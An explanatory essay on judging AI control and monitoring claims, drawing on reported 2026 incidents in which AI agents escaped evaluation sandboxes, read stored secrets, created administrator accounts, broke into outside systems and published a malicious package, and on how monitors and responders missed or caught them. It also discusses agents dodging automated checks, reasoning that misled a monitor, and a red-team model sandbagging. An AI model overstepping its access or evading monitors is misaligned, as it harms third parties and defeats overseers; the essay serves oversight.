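The alert that finally led OpenAI to the cause came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine in the research cluster and created an administrator account. The first of these came 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a response within 100 minutes would have prevented all three. The alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, which may explain part of the delay.

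The end of the response is also hard to date. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the breach, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Depending on what counts as stopping, the response to the 19 July alert took between five and a half hours and ten days. Evaluators need to define stopping before they time response drills.

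OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, the company says they should have triggered one.

### What the replay adds

In October, OpenAI said it had replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors running. In the replay, Diario TI reports, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent validation of it. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident, but Redwood Research says they concentrated on 7–13 July and didn't cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned fixes.

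OpenAI said in August that it had used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. If the replayed system includes those improvements, the replay has the same weakness as testing a threshold on the attacks used to choose it. It shows that OpenAI would probably catch the same incident again, but a different incident could be much harder to catch.

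The outside review counted roughly 1,200 agents. A monitor with only a 1% chance of flagging each one, independently, would almost certainly have flagged at least one by the end. The replayed system did raise an alert at some point, but this is therefore weak evidence of a high detection rate. The speed of the alert is better evidence, since few agents can have been involved in the first half hour.

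The length of the warning depends on which event it is measured from. On OpenAI's timeline, the first Hugging Face secrets leaked at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, more than 76 hours after agents regained internet access. An alert half an hour after they regained access would have given over three days' warning. The replay's figure of 30 hours seems to be measured from a later escape, probably the one on the night of 9 July, when an agent gained control of the machine hosting its sandbox and then got past the network controls.

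If so, the alert would have come too late for at least one outside system, because agents had already run code in a third party's application on the cloud service Modal at 08:30 on 9 July. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that OpenAI believes responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services". That is hard to reconcile with the timeline unless OpenAI meant Hugging Face specifically when it referred to "external services".

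Even after a prompt alert, a person still has to decide what to do. On 27 June people received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue. The replay tests coverage and detection and shows how much time responders would have had, but it can't show whether they would have acted in that time. OpenAI's newer rule requires teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, which should make a repeat less likely. But a responder who thought hacking was normal in a hacking evaluation might still have dismissed the flag.

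Limited night and weekend cover could also use up the warning time. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can currently wake someone at any hour, and alerts from other traffic are limited to working hours. If the working-hours limit applies to evaluations, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is twice the warning that OpenAI claims for the replay.

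OpenAI also tested a safeguard that works before an action runs, the automatic reviewer that its coding agent uses for risky requests. In preliminary tests on recordings from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recording tested. This result matters more for fast attacks than the 30-hour warning does, because an action can be blocked without waiting for a person to respond.

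### The September alert

In September 2026, a model in an OpenAI training run got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's expanded monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that the team could investigate while the run was still under way.

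The first four stages worked here. A monitor read the activity and flagged it, and a person looked at the flag and took it seriously. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models for 11 days while it strengthened its containment, and resumed on 1 October.

Whether the response came in time depends on which harm it was meant to prevent. The company was too late to prevent a breach of isolation, because the model had already reached the live internet when the flag was raised, but it was in time to prevent an attack on another company. An evaluator who defined the harm only after seeing the outcome could record this incident as either a success or a failure.

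The full response also took longer than the 18 minutes between the escape and the start of review, because someone still had to reach a verdict and stop the work. At the invented company, an audit takes 12 minutes and stopping an agent takes three. Adding those would give a response time of 33 minutes, which is fast enough to stop the attacks that take an hour to do their damage but not those that take five minutes.

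The alert also came from frontier training, for which OpenAI pages people around the clock. The same alert from another workload might have waited until morning. For estimating r, the three-minute reaction is a single observation under OpenAI's best conditions.

### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

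The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months because Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. The search that found them took about a day. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

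The victims hadn't raised the alarm either. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

The first search also missed an incident. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

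The first search found three of the four incidents now known. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of incidents it would find runs from 19% to 99%. The cause of the miss, a failure of coverage, is more informative than the percentage. The January incident was not among the 141,006 runs the search collected, so reading those runs more carefully would not have found it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

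Auditing the 9.2 million transcripts by hand at 12 minutes each would have taken 1.84 million hours, or more than 350 years for the invented company's four reviewers, so the check was possible only with automation. A developer that checks old transcripts by machine also needs to know what the machine misses. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time. The first stage would also have missed any sabotage that left no sign of internet access, such as a falsified research result.

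A company can look back to learn how often it failed and whom to warn, but this can't raise the catch probability for the incidents it finds, because the damage has already happened.

### How the four incidents ended

Anthropic's safeguards did not catch and stop any of the four incidents. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. The registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour.

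In another incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped on its own. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance. Control evaluators should count the case as a miss either way, because they assume an agent that wouldn't choose to stop.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors, which block actions before they run, reliably caught them. The classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic has studied in depth. New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning caught all the incidents except the Mythos 5 one, in which that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

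That miss is worrying because Anthropic is most concerned by the misalignment in the Mythos 5 incident. A different incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, had the most serious impact. The miss also weakens the case for relying solely on reading an agent's reasoning as a safeguard. Access to the reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here the reasoning gave an innocent explanation that the agent's actions didn't support.

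People made a similar mistake in July, when Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. The later assessment concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The July investigators already knew that something had gone wrong and had whole transcripts to read. A reviewer with 12 minutes and no warning would probably find the same explanation at least as convincing.

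### When no barrier stands in the way

On 4 August, AISI reported an incident from its cybersecurity testing. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier had failed. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use that access. AISI identified this as a possible cause.

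A test that needs internet access can't run in a sealed environment, so preventing harm depends on clear instructions and on a monitor or a person watching closely enough to step in. Instructions may help with an agent that is trying to do its task, but a control evaluation can't count them as a safeguard, because it assumes an agent that would ignore them.

Sometimes the person who intervenes works for neither the developer nor the tester. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes a separate case from May and June in which agents kept changing pages on a public wiki. A moderator restored the front page nine times. After the activity stopped on 22 June, he spent five more weeks cleaning up. No automated system caught the activity, and researchers worked out what had happened only later.

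The moderator limited the damage, as the package registry did in the Mythos 5 incident. But a developer shouldn't include such help in its catch probability unless it has tested how reliable that help is. Two organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing, and the next wiki might not have an attentive moderator.

### Comparing the incidents with the formula

The table sets the main incidents against the stages. A dash means that the case never reached that stage.

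| Incident | Monitored? | Flagged? | Reviewed? | Judged rightly? | Stopped in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June alert | Yes, by a security tool | Yes | Yes | No, the run continued | No |
| OpenAI, 5 July alert | Yes, by security monitoring | Yes, after a service failed | Yes | Partly | No, agents were back online by 8 July |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July | Not by the misalignment monitors | No | – | – | No |
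| OpenAI, attack on its own systems, 19 July | Yes, by a security tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, stopping began after 5½ hours |
| OpenAI, September training run | Yes | Yes, within 15 minutes | Yes, 3 minutes later | Yes | Too late to prevent internet access |
| Anthropic, January incident | No effective monitoring | No, found in August | – | – | No |
| Anthropic, three later incidents | No effective monitoring | No, found on 24 July | – | – | No |

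The Hugging Face breach and all four Anthropic incidents failed at the first step, coverage. At the invented company, 41.9% of harmful actions get through, and coverage failures account for 5.0 of those percentage points, or 12% of the misses. The same partner built the evaluations in which the four Anthropic incidents happened, so they are better counted as one observation, with the breach as a second. If the invented company's rates applied to this kind of work, two misses would both be coverage failures only 1.4% of the time. With coverage at 50% instead of 95%, the figure would be 52%. Anyone who had assumed 95% coverage for cybersecurity evaluations in early 2026 should have lowered that estimate sharply.

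However, the known incidents are a selected sample. A developer that searches transcripts nobody had read will mostly find failures of coverage. Failures of detection can stay hidden for much longer, because people have little reason to recheck a harmful action that a monitor has read and passed as harmless. Anthropic also searched for internet access, and Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its own systems. Quiet sabotage inside a company would be unlikely to be found either way.

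These agents were also pursuing the tasks they had been given. Anthropic found that its models never tried to hide evidence of their actions. OpenAI's agents did try to avoid automated checks, but the journalists Metz and Stone report that METR and Redwood found the agents tried less to avoid detection by people. An agent that planned to cause harm could conceal its aims from both automated checks and people, and could choose to act on a weekend or in a part of the company that nobody monitors.

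Some figures from these incidents apply to a planned attack better than others. Whether a system had a monitor didn't depend on the agent's intent, and the hours responders needed on 19 July are a fair guide to how slow a response can be. Detection and recognition rates are likely to be too high for a planned attack, because monitors and reviewers that catch an agent that isn't hiding may miss one that is.

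## Judging a published safety claim

Suppose the invented company announces that its safeguards stop 58% of harmful actions, and its board has to decide whether the agents may keep working. The board can't decide from that figure alone, because 58% may be enough if somebody can reverse any damage the agents do, but it is far too low if one action could leak every customer's records. The board needs a safety case, which connects the figure to a particular use of the agents.

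### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The company therefore has to say how much harm it would accept before it looks at the test results, because afterwards it could call almost any result acceptable. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | What the invented company might write |
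|---|---|
| Claim | On average, no more than five harmful actions a week get past the safeguards, and the company can reverse the damage from all of them. |
| Conditions of use | This version of the agent takes up to 100,000 actions a week on internal software. It has no access to customer records, model weights or backups. |
| Argument | The agent's permissions rule out irreversible damage. If it attempts ten harmful actions a week, the safeguards stop 58% of them, so about four get through. |
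| Evidence | Tests of the permissions, and the tests behind each stage's rate. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A new model or monitor, any irreversible damage, or too many planted attacks getting through. |

The evidence supports this claim only narrowly. The cheapest reliable set of tests described earlier gave an interval of 49% to 67% for the catch probability, and at 49%, slightly more than five of the ten harmful actions would get through on average. The claim is also only about the average, so even if the true catch probability is 58% and the outcomes are independent, six or more of the ten would get through about one week in five.

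A more serious weakness is that the company made up the figure of ten attempts a week. If the agent tried 20 harmful actions in a week, more than eight would get through the same safeguards. A hostile agent decides how often to try, so the company would do better to claim that its safeguards stop at least half of all attempts and to say separately how many attempts it could tolerate.

The argument also depends more on the permissions than on the 58% catch probability. If the agent found a way to reach the backups, the argument would fail even though the catch probability hadn't changed.

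A safety case should also give a numerical threshold for its withdrawal. Suppose the company plants 50 attacks every six months and withdraws the case if it stops 20 or fewer. If the true catch probability is 58%, the company would withdraw a sound case only about 1% of the time. But if the catch probability had fallen to 40%, it would wrongly keep the case 44% of the time. With a limit of 24, the chance of each mistake would be about 10%. A company under commercial pressure will probably prefer a limit of 20, so readers should ask which limit it chose and whether it chose before running the test.

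### Five figures to ask for

GovAI makes five recommendations to companies that monitor their agents offline, and they line up fairly well with the stages of the catch probability. GovAI wants companies to report:

1. the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. the fraction of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review
3. the fraction of those that reviewers escalate
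4. the time between an attack and its detection.

The fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean very little.

The first figure is a proxy for c, the second is d × q and the third is h. The invented company would report 95%, 80% and 90%, and a reader could multiply them to find that reviewers recognise 68% of harmful actions. The reader couldn't use the fourth figure to calculate the drop from 68% to 58%, because the company's delay came mainly after detection, while flags waited for a reviewer. When OpenAI's agents attacked its own systems in July, responders began stopping them five and a half hours after the alert. Companies should therefore also report the time from detection until the agent stops, and how quickly the agent could do serious damage.

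If a developer publishes only some of the figures, a reader can still work out the largest share of harmful actions its safeguards could stop. Suppose the developer reports that it monitors 95% of its agents' actions and that the monitor flags 80% of test attacks, but doesn't report what happens after a flag. Assuming that the coverage figure holds for harmful actions too, the safeguards stop somewhere between 0% and 76% of them.

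As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring, so readers can't even calculate a ceiling for other companies. GovAI criticized Anthropic for not saying how many test attacks reach a person. That omission became more important in August, when Anthropic revealed that a later filter had twice discarded most of the correct flags. The figure of about 50 transcripts a week describes the reviewers' workload, which could be the same whether they recognize 50% or 95% of the attacks they see.

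OpenAI has disclosed more about response speed, and it says its monitoring covers every internal deployment that uses tools. But without a numerical detection rate, the upper limit on the probability of catching an attack in that traffic stays near 100%, so a reader learns almost nothing about the actual probability. Fast responses help a lot if the monitor flags 90% of attacks, but not much if it flags 20%.

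### Better attackers than the ones in the test

Even if a company published all five figures, its results would hold only for attacks no better than the ones it tested. A real agent might be more capable than the red team, or know more about the safeguards because it works on the company's code every day. It might also recognise tests and save its best attempt for a real opportunity.

In control experiments, safeguards generally stop fewer attacks when the simulated attacker is stronger. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless thinks current models would find this very hard. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read their notes and brainstorming.

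That reassurance depends on the monitors covering the agent's planning and on the planning revealing what the agent intends. A reader can check both. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's newer monitors read the model's reasoning and was misled by it. METR's conclusion was about the models of mid-2026 and could stop being true when a developer releases a model that plans less openly.

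A monitor may flag even a strong attack because it looks artificial. Evaluators can check for this by constructing harmless transcripts with the same method as the attacks. If the monitor flags 80% of the synthetic attacks and 0.5% of real harmless work, but also 20% of the synthetic harmless transcripts, it probably caught some of the attacks because they looked synthetic. A developer that published only the first two figures would make its monitor look much better than it is.

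Developers can make three replies to the objection, and each of them helps to some extent.

A company can use stronger red teams. A skilled person with inside knowledge and several weeks to prepare is a much harder opponent than a model working from a list of suggested attacks. METR has now also red-teamed OpenAI's internal agent monitoring, and thezvi, in *AI #192*, sums up the result as "More work left to do". However, one expert's success shows that an attack can work, not how often attacks would succeed. If the company uses its newest model as the red team, a misaligned model could deliberately attack badly to make the safeguards look better. Comparing the model's success rate with that of human experts offers some protection, and if the humans succeed more often, the company should publish their rate.

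Developers can also leave a safety margin, as engineers do with pressure vessels. Suppose the invented company assumes that real attacks will escape the monitor and the reviewers twice as often as test attacks do. The detection rate falls from 80% to 60% and the recognition rate from 90% to 80%:

0.95 × 0.60 × 1 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.39

With that margin, the company can't claim to stop half of all attempts. To make that claim without changing anything else, it would need a monitor that detects about 89% of the test attacks.

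The size of the margin is hard to choose because nobody knows how much better a hostile agent would be than a red team. Engineers, by contrast, have a good idea of the pressure at which a vessel will rupture. Griffin and colleagues found that changing only the attacks raised a monitor's miss rate from under 1% to 23%, so a margin that doubled the lowest rate would have been far too small. A margin is still better than none, but the developer should explain how they chose it, and saying that they doubled the measured rate isn't enough.

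The last reply is to retest with every new model. This fixes out-of-date figures, and retesting the monitor is quick because a computer can run thousands of transcripts in a day. The parts that involve people are much slower. At two planted cases a week, the invented company would need about six months to measure its reviewers' recognition rate on 50 attacks, and by then it might well have another model. It could reuse some old results, such as the time it takes to shut down an agent, which probably doesn't depend on the model. The recognition rate does depend on it if the new model gives more convincing excuses.

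None of this removes the objection, but a developer can keep its claim honest by limiting it, for example to agents that are no more capable than its strongest red team and know no more about the monitor than that team did. "Our safeguards stop 58% of attacks by two experts who had three weeks and could read the monitor's instructions" sounds less impressive than "our safeguards stop 90% of attacks", but it gives a board much more useful information.

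### How Anthropic uses monitoring in its argument

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. The Next Web reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims rather than a single catch probability. Most of them concern how likely its models are to be misaligned, how capable they are of acting covertly, or how much harm would follow.

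Two of the eight are about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The first covers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from these "likely to be mitigated". The second covers unknown misalignment that is pervasive, which presumably means it affects the model's behaviour in general. Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe in this case.

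The second claim is the closest to what a control evaluation assumes, and it is the weaker of the two. Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is low therefore has to come largely from another claim, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the first place. Some invented numbers make this clearer. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is

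0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.02

The estimate would be 8% if the chance of such misalignment were 20%, and 40% under a strict control assumption, which sets that chance to 1. Monitoring helps this argument, but it couldn't support the conclusion alone.

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking this kind of misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It considers that each reason alone makes the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on whether one cause could undermine several of them at once, which is also the question when multiplying the miss rates of two monitors. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, both the alignment assessment and the experience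 with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument, along with covert capabilities stronger than it believes and capabilities or tendencies that change suddenly with scale.

The report separates threats that Anthropic could reverse from irreversible ones, which a review after the action would catch too late. So Anthropic's appendix describes blocking measures as well as monitoring: security for model weights, isolated environments for training and evaluation, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that stop actions. A good offline detection rate doesn't show that these blocking measures work, so a reader needs separate evidence for them.

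Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. The review might well catch mistakes, but a control case can't give it any weight, because a control case assumes that the model may slant its review to get a favourable verdict.

### What an outside review can confirm

METR published a review of the misalignment argument on 20 October. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. A reviewer can find weak steps in an argument and still agree with its conclusion, perhaps for other reasons. But a reader who wants to know whether the published argument supports the conclusion should pay more attention to METR's criticism of the method than to its agreement about the risk. That agreement is partly METR's own opinion of the models, and it wouldn't carry over to the next report if the same method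 were applied to more dangerous models.

How strongly the agreement supports the claim also depends on what METR had seen. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but not whether the company measured its coverage correctly or forgot a platform.

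Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions, that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process, and that METR's changes in response to Anthropic's comments were minor. That is good evidence about this review, but a veto still makes it harder to learn from a developer's reviews as a group. If half of all reviews were unfavourable and the developer blocked half of those, only a third of the published ones would be unfavourable. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced a new arrangement that gives independent evaluators much more access.

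Giving an evaluator more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. For its work on automated research at Anthropic, METR had a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

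A reader may have to choose between a review whose reasoning is fully published and one that rests on better evidence that outsiders can't check. The second is usually more useful for judging a catch probability, because a written report wouldn't show the most damaging mistakes. The extra access can help even before the reviewers start reading. Anthropic, for example, came across its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

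METR's approval of a safety report is stronger evidence because METR doesn't always give it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which was based on an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clearly represented, although METR wanted further analysis in places. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

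Any review also goes out of date. By 20 October, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, so some of the safeguards had changed since the period the report covered. This change was probably an improvement, but a reader can't assume that every change will be.

### The objection from safety engineers

Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, University of York, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The paper accepts that frontier AI needs something similar, but argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without most of the practice.

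Safety cases for AI differ from those in established industries mainly in when the work happens. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system, and they keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Tests are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. A developer that calls a finished model safe because tests found nothing wrong has left out the other parts of that argument.

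They also think this undermines the reason for using safety cases at all. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in safety-critical industries. If none of the techniques behind that record carry over, the record is irrelevant and the researchers should call their documents something else. In one of the more basic examples, an AI safety case gives evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. The same mistake is possible with the catch probability. "Our monitor flagged 98% of attacks" is evidence, but it takes several more steps to conclude that the deployment is safe.

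The worry behind this is what engineers call "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Greenblatt, one of the originators of AI control, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see a similar worry in this argument, and reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

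A defender of control could answer that part of the criticism does not apply, because a control evaluation assumes that the model's training went wrong. AISI researchers have sketched a safety case on this basis. But this answer covers only the model. The history of the safeguards also matters, including who designed the permissions and whether anybody checked that the monitor was connected, because a test at the end can easily miss a bad decision made a year earlier.

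The incidents of 2026 also support the York group on timing. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation and the September escape in a training run, so a safety case written only for a deployment decision would have come too late for both. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models deployed externally and "in some cases" internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A model still in training doesn't obviously fall under either.

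Requiring a safety case before a training run may start or continue would close that gap and let a company set the grounds for withdrawal while it would still lose relatively little by stopping. Feakins and colleagues would probably want this to be an early version of one continuous case, since they criticise a proposal to write a separate case for pretraining. A monitor's blind spot that shows up in training matters just as much after release, and it is easier to lose track of when two teams write separate documents.

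### Questions to put to any claim

- How much harm would the developer accept? It should give the number of harmful actions that may get through in a stated period, and the number of attempts it assumed.
- How much of the agents' activity does the monitor read? There should be a percentage for each type of deployment, with training and evaluations listed separately.
- How many attacks reach a person? The useful figure is the share of planted attacks that arrive in front of a reviewer after every filter.
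- How often do reviewers judge those attacks correctly? The developer should give the share they escalate, and the average number of minutes they spend on each.
- How long does it take to stop the agent? Readers need the typical time and the slowest tenth, measured from the harmful action, and the shortest time in which an agent could do serious damage.
- How strong were the attackers? The developer should give the catch probability against its best red team, with the number of weeks the team had and the share of the safeguards it knew about.
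- How many tests lie behind the result? Each rate should come with the number of independent attacks or drills and a confidence interval.
- Can the reviewers keep up? The number of flags in a normal week and in the busiest week should appear next to the number of audits people can do.
- When does the claim expire? It should name the model version, a date, and the number of missed attacks that would make the developer withdraw it.
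- What did the outside reviewers see? The developer should state how many of their important findings depended on evidence that it redacted.
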